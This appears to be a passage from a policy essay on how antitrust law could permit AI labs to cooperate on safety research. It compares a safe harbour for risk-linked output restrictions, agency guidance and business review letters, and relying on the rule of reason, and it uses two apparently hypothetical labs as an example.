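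If Alder and Birch failed the "exclusive purpose" test, they would be back under ordinary antitrust law, where their original contract was already fairly safe. Just Security's article, whose writers helped develop an earlier version of the proposal, argues that ordinary law is too slow for security work. Researchers who discover a dangerous flaw need to call another company that day, with no formal contract to notify the government about, and a business review letter can take months. That is a good argument for protecting urgent warnings, but a weaker one for protecting a research project that two labs plan for years.

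Felstead proposes amending the 1984 Act, which does not cover agreements to restrict output, so that it allows restrictions "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation" for a limited time. The discovery of a dangerous ability might trigger such a restriction. The labs would then need to recognise a danger that had already appeared, which is easier than predicting what a technique will be worth. Deciding what research to allow during the pause would be harder. If the labs had stopped building larger models in 2020 and spent the time on human feedback, they would have ended the pause with much better products.

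Guidance from the agencies works only if officials can describe acceptable cooperation in general terms, which they could do by listing contract terms instead of research topics. Ferguson may be open to this, since as a commissioner in 2024 he dissented from the vote to withdraw the old guidelines. A business review letter depends on the project staying as the companies described it. A letter that approved "learning from human preferences" in 2019 would have been a poor guide to the same project by 2026.

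Leaving the law alone requires the fewest assumptions, because courts applying the rule of reason examine an agreement's effect on competition and never have to decide whether the research was really about safety. The drawback is that cautious lawyers may refuse to approve useful work. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted in a 2024 analysis that without guidance or a safe harbour, legal teams at the leading labs would allow hardly any cooperation between ordinary employees of different labs. The forum members' silence about countering distillation fits that prediction, although they may have had other reasons for not discussing it with their rivals.
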